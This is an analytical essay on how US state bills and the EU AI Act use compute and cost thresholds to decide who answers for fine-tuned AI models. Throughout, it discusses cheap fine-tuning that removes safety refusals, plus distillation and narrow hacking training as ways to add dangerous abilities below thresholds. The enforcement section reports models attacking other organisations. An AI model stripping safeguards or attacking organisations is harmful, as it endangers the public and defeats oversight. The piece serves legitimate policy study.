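| 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁵ | 25% |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 1.25 × 10²⁶ | 6% |
| 10²⁷ | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 3% |

The fixed number was slightly more lenient than the 25% rule for the smallest covered models and much stricter for very large ones. Someone who fine-tuned a model trained with 10²⁷ operations would have become responsible after adding only 3% to that total. A project of 3 × 10²⁵ operations is large on any model, and whoever runs one can probably afford to test the result. The rule may therefore be fair even though the base developer had done nearly all the training.

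The duty to give derivative developers the information they needed to apply the 25% rule probably ended with the version that the California Legislature dates to 20 June. The clause cited that rule by number, so it would have made no sense once the committee removed the rule.

The committee was not confident in the new threshold. A base developer would have to guarantee that a model remained safe after fine-tuning with almost a third of the original compute, and the committee wrote, "It is not clear that this is possible." Its comparison with GPT-4 had shown that far less fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour.

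The committee kept the figure anyway, but proposed that a new state regulator, the Frontier Model Division, update it from 2027 as evidence accumulated. The regulator would have had to follow the scientific literature and accepted standards, and target the models that posed the greatest risk. This was a sensible response to uncertainty, but developers of derivative models could not be sure where the threshold would be in three years.

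### August: a minimum cost

Small developers had reason to worry about that power, because a regulator that took the committee's comparison seriously might have cut the threshold from 3 × 10²⁵ operations to a tiny fraction of that, which ordinary fine-tuning projects would have crossed. In August, legislators added a second condition, under which fine-tuning would create a new covered model only if it also cost more than $10 million at the average market price of cloud computing when the fine-tuning began.

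Calvin, whose organisation co-sponsored the bill, called the $10 million threshold permanent because no government agency could change it. The same amendments abolished the Frontier Model Division and gave the power to update the compute figures to the Government Operations Agency, an existing state agency. It could have raised or lowered the 3 × 10²⁵ figure, but the $10 million would have changed only with inflation.

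A derivative developer with a budget below $10 million could therefore have ignored the threshold without estimating its compute. But the $10 million minimum would also have prevented the agency from ever making anyone responsible for a cheaper run, even if research had shown that such runs could add dangerous abilities.

### What a run at the threshold would cost

On H100 chips at an assumed utilisation of 40%, 3 × 10²⁵ operations take

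(3 × 10²⁵) / (9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 21 million chip-hours

or about 18 days on 50,000 chips. At $1 per chip-hour the run costs $21 million, and at $2 it costs $42 million. The price would have to fall below about $0.47 before the run cost less than $10 million.

thezvi cites a rough estimate from early 2024 by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that 10²⁶ operations would cost $70 million, or $110 million on rented A100 chips. The first figure works out at about $1 per H100-hour under the assumptions above, which fits the lower end of this range. The last row of the table shows the price at which the two fine-tuning conditions would coincide.

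| Price of 10²⁶ operations | Cost of the 1.2 × 10²⁶ base model | Cost of fine-tuning with 3 × 10²⁵ | Operations that $10 million buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| $110 million | $132 million | $33 million | 0.9 × 10²⁵ |
| $70 million | $84 million | $21 million | 1.4 × 10²⁵ |
| $33 million | $40 million | $10 million | 3 × 10²⁵ |

At either of Clark's prices, a run would have passed $10 million well before it reached 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Since the bill required both, the compute condition would have determined when responsibility passed to the derivative developer. The cost condition would have become the deciding one once the price of computing had fallen by about half from $70 million. Clark expected Nvidia's next chips to reduce costs much further, so this could have happened within a few years. After that, each fall in price would have let a derivative developer do more fine-tuning without becoming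 responsible.

In the middle row, 10²⁶ operations cost $70 million and the base model costs $84 million, which is below the $100 million minimum for a covered model. SB 1047 would not have applied to that model or to anyone who fine-tuned it, however much they spent. At that price, a base model needed more than 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations to be covered. thezvi drew the same conclusion about base models in June, writing that the 10²⁶ requirement was effectively dead and that the $100 million requirement had replaced it.

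The bill calculated the cost of training the base model using prices from when that training began, and the cost of fine-tuning using prices from when the fine-tuning began. If 10²⁶ operations cost $110 million when the developer began training the base model, it would have been a covered model. If the price had dropped to $30 million by the time someone began fine-tuning it, 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have cost $9 million. Responsibility would have stayed with the base developer until the fine-tuning reached 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of about $10 million.

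Removing refusals costs far less than any of this. Fine-tuning the same model on 100 million tokens takes 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations, or about $170 at Clark's lower price. In practice, the threshold separated companies building a substantially new model from everybody else.

### A gap in the final wording

The California Legislature's August amendment seems to have introduced a mistake into the final text. It added the phrase about a cost above $10 million to the definition of a covered model, where it belonged, but also to the definition of a derivative. Under a literal reading, a fine-tuned copy was a derivative only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

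| Fine-tuning compute | Cost of $10 million or less | Cost above $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3 × 10²⁵ operations | Neither | Derivative |
| Above 3 × 10²⁵ operations | Neither | New covered model |

Nearly all real fine-tuning falls in the top left cell. A copy fine-tuned for $200 to remove its refusals would have been neither a derivative nor a new covered model. The other parts of the definition covered unmodified copies, copies with modifications "unrelated to fine-tuning", and copies combined with other software, so they don't obviously include such a copy. A person who removed a model's refusals by editing its weights would therefore have made a derivative, but a person who removed them by cheap fine-tuning might not have.

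The drafters almost certainly did not mean this. Before August the bill had no cost condition in either definition, and Foley & Lardner described derivatives as including copies fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10²⁵ operations. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned guide to the August text, defines a derivative as a copy or modified version of a covered model. Calvin and the guide say that someone who spends less than $10 million on fine-tuning is not a developer and has no obligations. That is also true under the literal text, but it concerns the duties of whoever does the fine-tuning. The definition of a derivative determined whether the base model's developer remained responsible for the fine-tuned copy.

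A court could have closed the gap in several ways. It could have treated a fine-tuned copy as a derivative once someone combined it with other software, such as a chat application, although this would not clearly have covered weights published on their own. It could have held that the copy was still a covered model because its training, including the original run, had used more than 10²⁶ operations. But that reading would have made every fine-tuned copy a covered model and left the separate rule for large fine-tuning runs without a purpose. Or it could have treated the cost phrase as an obvious mistake and applied the bill as evidently intended.

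Even under the literal reading, the base developer would still have had some responsibility. The bill's definition of critical harm included harm that a covered model had "materially enabled", and an original model could enable harm through a copy that was not legally a derivative. The bill's testing duties also referred to modifications in general. But the safeguard duty and the ban on risky releases both named derivatives, and a defendant facing a penalty of millions of dollars would have argued that such a copy fell outside them.

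The wording caused a second problem when someone fine-tuned a model that had already been fine-tuned. A large run created a new covered model only if it started from a covered model, but the definition of "developer" also included people who fine-tuned a covered model's derivative. Suppose Ana spent $1,000 on fine-tuning and published the result, and a company then spent $30 million training Ana's version. Under a literal reading, the company had started from something that was neither a covered model nor a derivative, so it could have argued that the threshold did not apply.

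The bill could have avoided both problems by defining a derivative more simply, as any copy or modified version of a covered model, at any number of steps, that was not itself a new covered model. Every modified copy would then have fallen into exactly one category.

### What the base developer owed for derivatives

Under the California Legislature's final text, the base developer had to write a safety protocol before training began. The protocol had to include a procedure for testing whether the model, or any derivative, posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It had to explain in detail how the tests would assess later modifications, expressly including fine-tuning, access to tools, the removal of safeguards and combination with other software. It also had to address the possibility that someone would use the model to create another covered model, so the developer could not ignore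 fine-tuning large enough to cross the threshold.

Earlier versions from April and early June required testing to include fine-tuning by outside experts trying to demonstrate dangerous abilities. This is close to the worst-case test OpenAI ran on gpt-oss a year later. The final version let the developer choose the method and required it to take reasonable care, where earlier drafts had required "reasonable assurance" of safety.

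The flexible standard of reasonable care would have become stricter as the industry improved. In applying it, a court could have considered how rigorously a developer had investigated the risks and whether its protocol was worse than those of developers of comparably powerful models. Once several companies had published worst-case tests, another developer would have found it harder to defend releasing weights after testing only whether the model refused harmful requests.

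Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. It would also have had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place against harm from derivatives and to make such harm traceable to the model that caused it. It could not have released the model if the model or its derivatives still posed an unreasonable risk. It would have had to review these measures every year and, from 2026, pay for an annual outside audit.

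Other duties applied only to derivatives under the developer's control. The developer had to be able to shut those down, protect them from unsafe modification and report safety incidents involving them within 72 hours. These duties didn't cover copies on other people's computers, which the developer couldn't have shut down. For an open-weight model, the bill's effect therefore depended almost entirely on what the developer did before publishing the weights.

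A derivative developer that crossed the threshold would have had all the same duties for its new model, and would have needed a protocol, security measures and a testing plan in place before fine-tuning began. It would therefore have had to estimate the size of the run in advance, which would have been fairly easy because the threshold was a fixed number of operations.

For a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the covered model. The bill did not specify whether, for a fine-tuned model, that cost included the original training. If a company had fine-tuned the 400-billion-parameter model at the threshold, with 10²⁶ operations priced at $110 million, the maximum would have been $3.3 million counting only the fine-tuning and $16.5 million counting the original training too. The lower figure seems fairer,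 since the company paid only for its own run, but the higher one better reflects what the model could do.

### The veto

The Assembly passed SB 1047 on 28 August 2024 and the Senate on 29 August. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024).

Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill was not based on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities" (quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*, 2025). He said that regulation had to keep pace with the technology. He also argued in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

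The objection about size is serious for any compute threshold. A company could have taken a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, below the bill's training threshold, and fine-tuned it on dangerous biology. Neither the company nor the base developer would have had any obligations under the bill. The objection is weaker for models above the training threshold, because the separate fine-tuning threshold determined who was responsible for a modified model. When fine-tuning used less compute than that, the drafters meant the base developer to remain responsible.

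The bill also addressed the complaint about keeping pace by requiring the Government Operations Agency to update both compute figures every year from 2027. But the agency could not have changed the dollar amounts, which would have mattered more as computing became cheaper.

### California's SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, which published its final report in June 2025. Wiener then rewrote another bill, SB 53, to require transparency from the largest developers. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) reported that SB 53, unlike its predecessor, would not make developers liable for harm their models caused.

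The July 2025 draft covered anyone who had trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It had no threshold for fine-tuning, so it was unclear, as in early June 2024, whether it would cover a company that added 3 × 10²⁵ operations to the 400-billion-parameter model. The resulting model would have had 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations of training in total, but the company would have supplied only a fifth of them.

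Some parts of the draft did cover modified models. Developers would have had to publish a report before deploying a "substantially modified version" of an existing model, and to explain how they decided when a modification was substantial. Deployment included making a model available for others to modify or copy, so publishing weights would have counted. According to the committee's analysis, the draft would also have allowed California's Attorney General, from 2027, to redefine which developers it covered. The Attorney General would have had to consider whether people could tell before training that the law applied to them, and whether outsiders could check. Both are hard under a relative threshold when the base model's developer does not disclose how much compute it used.

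#### How the enacted law counts fine-tuning

SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A frontier developer is someone who has trained or started to train such a model, and has used or intends to use that much computing power on it.

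This wording clearly covers a company that keeps training its own model, so the company can't avoid the law by dividing the work into stages. If it uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations at first and another 3 × 10²⁵ later, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the company is a frontier developer.

It is less clear how the threshold applies to someone who fine-tunes another company's model. If the original developer's compute counts towards the total, anyone who fine-tunes the 400-billion-parameter model exceeds the threshold from the first step, because the base model alone took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. Even a hobbyist who fine-tuned it on recipes would be a frontier developer, which legislators probably did not intend.

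The more natural reading counts only the derivative developer's own compute, since the definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use". On this reading, a derivative developer becomes a frontier developer only after using more than 10²⁶ operations itself. For the example model, this would require training all the weights on about 42 trillion tokens, using 83% as much compute as the original training. That is more than three times the fine-tuning threshold in SB 1047 and would cost between $70 million and $110 million at Clark's 2024 prices. A company could exceed 10²⁶ operations by fine-tuning a very large open-weight model, but few would.

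The narrower reading leaves a gap when two companies each do part of the training. If one trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and releases the weights, and another adds 3 × 10²⁵, the finished model has had more than 10²⁶ operations of training, but neither company has used that many. The model would exceed the compute threshold but have no frontier developer. SB 1047 would not have covered this case either, because the original was not a covered model.

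#### The revenue test

SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for large frontier developers, defined as those that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The committee had proposed a threshold of $100 million in July. Large frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, and must report serious safety incidents.

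Revenue is much easier to check than compute, and a revenue threshold keeps the most expensive duties off companies that could not afford them. But revenue is a poor measure of danger. A well-funded start-up might spend $100 million on fine-tuning before it had any customers, and would then have fewer duties than an established company that had done the same training.

SB 53 has no counterpart to SB 1047's ban on releasing a model whose derivatives pose an unreasonable risk. Large developers of base models have to explain in their frameworks how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, which should include the risk that someone modifies a model after release, but they largely choose their own standards. The law's effect on open-weight releases will therefore depend on what developers promise and whether outsiders notice when they fall short.

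### New York's RAISE Act

As New York's legislators passed it in 2025, the RAISE Act applied to models that had cost at least $100 million to train, according to MultiState. Fine-tuning an open model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have cost perhaps $21 million, well below that threshold.

The act as first passed treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself if the distilled model's own compute cost more than $5 million. This went further than SB 1047, whose definitions covered copies of a model but not a separate model trained on its outputs. But the act's duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models, so they would not have covered a small company that distilled one.

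Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing amendments with legislators that brought it closer to SB 53. The amendments replaced the spending test with a $500 million revenue test, as in California. The amended act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Because the amended act was modelled on California's law, the developer of a derivative model in New York will probably face the same question about whose compute counts.

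### Federal pre-emption

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state laws like these. SB 1047 provided that it would not apply where federal law pre-empted it. In mid-2025 Congress considered a moratorium that would have largely blocked states from enforcing AI-specific rules, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. MultiState expected the idea to return if Congress attempted its own AI law.

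In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so California's and New York's rules stand unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down. If Congress replaced them with a federal law, it would have to decide how to count fine-tuning, and it could be clearer than SB 53 by stating whether the developer of a derivative model must include the base model's compute in its total.

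## The European Union's one-third rule

The European Union's AI Act puts its duties for general-purpose models on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. Recital 97, one of the Act's explanatory paragraphs, states that modifying or fine-tuning a model can produce a new one, but the Act does not specify when the person who does so becomes the new model's provider. The Act is clearer about AI systems, the products that companies build around models. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that someone whose modification makes a system high-risk may become its new provider.

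Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a downstream modifier becomes the provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute.

### When the rule applies

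The original model must be general-purpose. The European Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that can only transcribe speech does not qualify, however much compute its training used.

The modifier also has to be independent of the original developer. The Commission treats everything a provider does to its own model after the main pre-training run as part of that model's lifecycle, and Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) confirms that the one-third test applies only to downstream companies. Moonshot could therefore add any amount of reinforcement learning to Kimi K3 without creating a new model under the rule, while another company doing the same work would have to measure the compute it used. When a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, which company counts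 as the modifier may depend on who controls the weights, normally the host.

The duties begin only when someone places the modified model on the EU market, which means supplying it there in the course of a commercial activity. Giving the model away can count, and so can using it internally if that use is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. A hobbyist who uploads a fine-tuned model with no commercial purpose may fall outside the rules.

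A company can also become a provider without training anything. If the original developer has clearly excluded a model from the EU market, including as part of other products, a company that builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU counts as the model's provider. Meta's licence for Llama 4 probably doesn't meet this condition, because it lets people in the EU use products that contain the multimodal models it otherwise withholds from them.

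### Working out the threshold

A modifier first looks for the original model's training compute in the model card or asks the developer. If the developer hasn't disclosed it, the modifier has to estimate it from tokens or chip-hours. The modifier uses a fixed threshold only if it can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it. That threshold is one third of 10²³ FLOP for most general-purpose models, and one third of 10²⁵ FLOP for those with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ FLOP.

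The hypothetical 400-billion-parameter model took 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the Act presumes that it has systemic risk. If the modifier knows the original compute, the threshold is

(1.2 × 10²⁶) / 3 = 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

and if not, it is

10²⁵ / 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Disclosing the base model's training compute therefore raises the threshold twelvefold. A modifier who knows the figure can train all the weights on about 16.7 trillion tokens before reaching the threshold, compared with 1.4 trillion for one who doesn't. At Jack Clark's lower 2024 price, the computing would cost $28 million and $2.3 million respectively. A base developer that wants modifiers to become responsible sooner has a reason not to disclose the figure.

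The effect of not knowing varies a great deal between models.

| Original model | Its training compute | Threshold if known or estimated | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic risk | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 4 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Systemic risk | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| No systemic risk | 9 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²² |
| No systemic risk | 3 × 10²³ | 10²³ | 3.3 × 10²² |

The fallback is harshest for models just below the systemic-risk level. Training a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A modifier who knew this figure could train the model on another 5 trillion tokens before reaching the threshold, but one who did not would reach it after 56 billion tokens, at a cost of about $23,000. A company teaching the model a new language might well use that much text. Yet the fallback for a slightly larger model with systemic risk, which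 is presumably more dangerous, is a hundred times as high.

Which threshold applies therefore depends largely on what counts as being able to estimate the original model's training compute. The European Commission refers modifiers to the same instructions as providers, including the 30% margin of error. An outsider's guess that could be wrong by a factor of ten would hardly meet that standard, so a cautious modifier with nothing better would use the fallback. The Commission does not say whether a modifier may rely on a minimum figure. For example, if the developer of the 100-billion-parameter model disclosed only that it had used at least 10 trillion tokens, the true threshold would be at least 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

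### What a new provider has to do

Crossing the threshold brings fairly light duties if the original model has no systemic risk. Recital 109 limits them to the modification, so the new provider has to document only its changes. Its copyright policy and public summary of training content need to cover only the data it added. If it is based outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative in the EU.

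A modifier can also use the open-source exemption if its own release meets the conditions. It would then need only the copyright policy and the summary. Accidentally crossing the low fallback threshold would therefore be inconvenient but manageable for someone who publishes weights under a permissive licence.

The duties are much heavier if the original model has systemic risk, because the European Commission presumes that the modified version has it too. The new provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, which may happen before training ends. The notification must give the compute to two significant figures and explain how the provider estimated it. The provider must also evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, and assess and reduce its systemic risks. It must report serious incidents and protect the model and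 its hardware against attack.

The Commission limits the earlier duties to the modification but doesn't repeat that limit when it describes these further duties. That makes sense for risk assessment, because measuring how fine-tuning has changed a model's hacking ability requires testing the whole modified model.

A new provider may argue in its notification that its model has no systemic risk, for example because it is much less capable than the most advanced models. It can't base this argument on safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model with good safeguards still has systemic risk, which the provider is managing. This is especially sensible for open-weight models, since the next person to fine-tune the model may remove the safeguards.

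### What the original provider owes modifiers

The AI Act requires two sets of documents, one for the authorities and one for companies that build the model into their own AI systems. Only the set for the authorities has to include training compute. The European Commission says that providers must give these companies their set without waiting for a request and keep it up to date. The companies' set has to cover the model, its training data, acceptable uses and instructions for integration.

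A person who fine-tunes a model and republishes the weights without building a product may not be entitled to either set of documentation, because it is unclear whether they count as one of the companies that must receive it under the Act.

The open-source exemption exempts developers of models without systemic risk from providing both sets of documents. They must instead publish information about use that covers at least the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means of integrating it. Anyone can read this information, including modifiers who have no product, but it doesn't have to include compute either. The European Commission's guidelines expressly allow a qualifying licence to contain proportionate safety restrictions, although its shorter questions and answers don't mention them.

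The developer of the 400-billion-parameter model can't use the exemption, so it must supply documents to companies regardless of its licence. Those companies might still not learn the model's training compute, which determines whether their threshold is 4 × 10²⁵ or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Since August 2026 they have had an official channel for complaints about a model provider's documentation, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). A complaint about a missing compute figure would probably fail, because the provider has no duty to share it with them.

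### Why one third

The European Commission expects a modification of this size to change a model significantly. It gives a reason for each group of duties. Authorities and companies that use the model may need to know about the change. The modifier has probably used enough new data to raise copyright questions. If the original model has systemic risk, its provider could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large modification would alter that risk.

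These are good reasons for having a threshold, but they would support a quarter or a half just as well. The Commission cites no experiment in which models changed significantly at around one third. In the experiments on safety training, refusals disappeared after fine-tuning with far less compute than that.

The Commission argues more convincingly for a relative threshold. Training on a given amount of data takes more compute in a larger model, so a fixed FLOP threshold would let people add less data to large models than to small ones. But a relative threshold also depends on how much data the developer used to train the original. Suppose two developers each train a 400-billion-parameter model, one on 10 trillion tokens and the other on 50 trillion. A modifier could add 3.3 trillion tokens to the first model before reaching the threshold, but 16.7 trillion to the second. Adding 5 trillion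 tokens would therefore make someone the provider if they modified the first model but not if they modified the second.

The Commission's April 2025 draft may have set a fixed threshold. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines* puts it at about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, while Orrick describes the draft as already using one third of the original model's compute. The fixed figure seems more likely because, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), the draft presumed that models trained with more than 10²² FLOP were general-purpose, and a third of that is 3.3 × 10²¹. If the figure was fixed, the final guidelines raised the threshold for the 400-billion-parameter model about 12,000-fold. Under the draft, a company would have become that model's provider after training it on only 1.4 billion tokens.

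The Commission accepts that few modifications may currently meet its criterion. It calls the criterion primarily forward-looking, and thinks more modifiers may become providers as they use more compute.

### Whether a smaller modification could count

In the guidelines, one third is only an "indicative criterion" for a significant change. Read literally, this means a modification below one third could still make someone a provider if the change was significant, and one above it might not if the change was insignificant. The European Commission expressly allows exceptions in both directions to its 10²³ criterion for general-purpose models. It sets out none for modifiers, though it says that every case needs individual assessment.

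Law firms differ on how strict the one-third threshold is. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) says that compute is not the only criterion that could show a significant enough change. Freshfields writes that a significant change "is assumed" above one third, and mentions no other way to establish one. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* says that a modifier above the threshold will "generally" be considered the provider, which leaves room for exceptions. The European Commission's questions and answers come closest to a fixed rule, saying that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when" they use more than a third.

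Orrick's reading fits the guidelines better, and only this reading can close a gap in the rules. Suppose a company takes a model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and adds 2.5 × 10²⁴, or 31%. The Commission counts the compute used to train existing weights towards a new model's total, so the modified model reaches 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. But the original developer never trained a model above that level, and the company added less than one third of the original compute. Unless the Commission treats the modification as a significant change in systemic risk, it is hard to see who would owe the additional duties.

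The Commission makes modifiers responsible above the one-third threshold partly because the original provider can't foresee what such large modifications will do. Removing refusals can make a capable model much easier to misuse, but a provider can easily foresee that somebody will spend $200 on doing so, and can test for the result before release. The Commission's reasoning therefore supports holding the original provider responsible in that case.

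According to Orrick, the guidelines also don't settle whether one modifier's successive changes add up. If a company fine-tuned the 400-billion-parameter model three times, using 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP each time, no single run would reach the threshold of 4 × 10²⁵, but the total would be 5.4 × 10²⁵. Orrick advises modifiers to keep a running count, which is sensible because a company could otherwise avoid the threshold by dividing its training into stages.

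### Revisions and enforcement up to December 2026

The European Commission has said it will revise its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) when experience or new technology makes this necessary. In May 2026, its official page for the guidelines still listed only the July 2025 version.

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand information, evaluate models, and require a provider to reduce risks or recall a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For companies with turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, which could easily be more than a modifier spent on training. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A modifier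 who starts from one of those older models and crosses the threshold now would probably not get the extra time, because the modified model is new.

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. Some requests concerned safety and security. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the office.

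In October the AI Office also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their models had attacked other organisations, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, citing Bloomberg's unnamed sources, said formal investigations might begin in December or January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the answers.

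None of these reports identifies a company that became a provider by modifying someone else's model. The reports do not name the 30 or more companies that had not published summaries, so one of those companies could be such a provider.

In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall could stop a provider from supplying an open-weight model in the EU, but it would not reach copies that people had already downloaded. The Commission can also evaluate models before release (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), which would be a much better time to intervene with open-weight models.

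## Responsibility for derivatives below the threshold

Removing a model's refusals takes so little compute that it falls below every fine-tuning threshold in American and European rules. Gomes calls this a regulatory blind spot, because the people who make the most dangerous modifications stay far below the threshold at which they would take on a developer's duties.

The size of the gap depends on the run, so the table compares two runs with the thresholds for the hypothetical 400-billion-parameter model. The smaller run uses 200,000 tokens, which is the Assembly committee's estimate for 50 to 100 examples. That many examples can be enough to break safety training.

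| Fine-tuning run | Compute | SB 1047's threshold (3 × 10²⁵) is higher by | The EU's threshold (4 × 10²⁵) is higher by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 tokens | 4.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | 63 million times | 83 million times |
| 100 million tokens | 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 125,000 times | 167,000 times |

The gap in compute is therefore a factor of 100,000 to 100 million. Training on the same examples five times would narrow it only by a factor of five. SB 1047's $10 million minimum was 50,000 times the $200 that Lermen and colleagues spent fine-tuning Llama 2.

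Lawmakers could not fix this by lowering the threshold. The threshold would have to fall to about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and anyone who trained the model on a single long book would then count as its developer. Even a threshold that low would still not cover people who edit the weights.

### What the threshold measures

Defenders of a threshold can reply that its purpose is to identify who built the model's abilities, not who removed a safeguard. Someone who spends $200 on removing refusals has added almost nothing to those abilities, so responsibility stays with the base developer, as SB 1047's drafters intended. On this view, a small fine-tuning run is not a loophole, because the base developer should have expected it and tested for it before release.

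The reply assumes that the base developer has duties. In the EU, normally only the provider of a model with systemic risk must assess and reduce its dangers. If someone removes the refusals from a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold, neither that person nor the base developer has to find out what the altered copy can do. Gomes is right about this gap.

It also assumes that a small amount of fine-tuning adds little ability. That is true of removing refusals, but a developer can aim the same compute at one dangerous skill. Suppose someone has the 400-billion-parameter model generate 10 billion tokens of attempts at hacking exercises, scores them automatically and trains all the weights on them. This takes

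8 × (4 × 10¹¹) × 10¹⁰ = 3.2 × 10²² FLOP

or about $22,000 at Jack Clark's lower 2024 price. It is still more than 900 times below SB 1047's threshold. If the training worked, this person would have built a real ability and would have owed nothing for it.

Whether it would work is uncertain. OpenAI trained gpt-oss for hacking with far better resources and saw no clear improvement, but a base model that is already a competent agent may benefit more from such training.

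Distillation is a clearer problem for the reply. Researchers have improved models with as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger one. At an assumed 10,000 tokens each, training the 400-billion-parameter model on that many examples takes 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a millionth of the threshold. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a statement the company published in July 2026 that distillation is much more compute-efficient than training from scratch and could bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier. Anthropic has an interest in the matter because it sells access to models that others distil, but the claim about efficiency is hard to dispute.

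In that case the new ability comes from the teacher model. The base developer didn't build it, and couldn't have tested for it if the teacher came out later. Assigning responsibility by compute ratio therefore makes sense when someone only removes refusals, but can put it on the wrong party when someone adds a narrow skill. A worst-case test that includes narrow training would only partly solve this.

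### Who should answer for small derivatives

#### The base developer

thezvi holds the base developer responsible for anything less than a major retraining. His best argument is about incentives. If responsibility ended the first time anyone fine-tuned a model, he writes, the result would be much like having no rules for open models, because developers could add precautions that are trivial to undo. They could then publish a dangerous model with a thin layer of refusals and blame whoever removed it.

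Foreseeability supports holding the base developer responsible, because no large company can now claim to be surprised when someone removes its model's refusals. The base developer is also the only party that can act before the weights are public, and it is usually easy to find and able to pay.

The sponsors of SB 1047 accepted a limit on this responsibility. The final bill covered only harm that a model had caused or "materially enabled". Calvin gives the example of a bad actor who modifies a safe model into a dangerous one. If that person could just as easily have made a dangerous model from scratch, and access to the developer's model didn't help, the developer did not materially enable the harm. He says the amendment was meant to preserve ordinary tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm.

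Choosing the comparison is difficult. Hardly any attackers could train a capable model from scratch, so by Calvin's comparison almost every capable open model helps them. But an attacker could often have downloaded a rival model instead. If courts accepted that as a defence, the developers of five equally capable models could each say that theirs made no difference, and none of them would be held responsible for the harm.

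The June 2024 version of the bill dealt better with equally dangerous rival models. Its test was whether the harm would be significantly more difficult to cause without access to any covered model that had failed to qualify for an exemption as safe. A developer could not use such a rival model as an excuse, because the test assumed that model was unavailable too. The phrase "materially enabled" left the courts to decide whether that excuse was valid.

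Calvin also describes an exception for public information. It applied only if an ordinary person could reasonably obtain the information, so the exception would not have covered a model that combined obscure virology papers into a plan for a weapon.

#### The person who modified or used the model

Open-source critics of SB 1047 wanted responsibility to fall on those who modify or use a model after its release. thezvi, who opposed them, summarizes their view as saying that once someone fine-tunes a model at all, it is no longer the first developer's responsibility. Their case is stronger than his summary suggests. The modifier and the attacker each made a deliberate choice that the base developer neither saw nor wanted. And because no known method preserves refusals against a determined attacker, a developer that answers for every copy with its refusals removed is in effect answering for the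 decision to publish. A small laboratory or university could not bear that risk, however careful it was.

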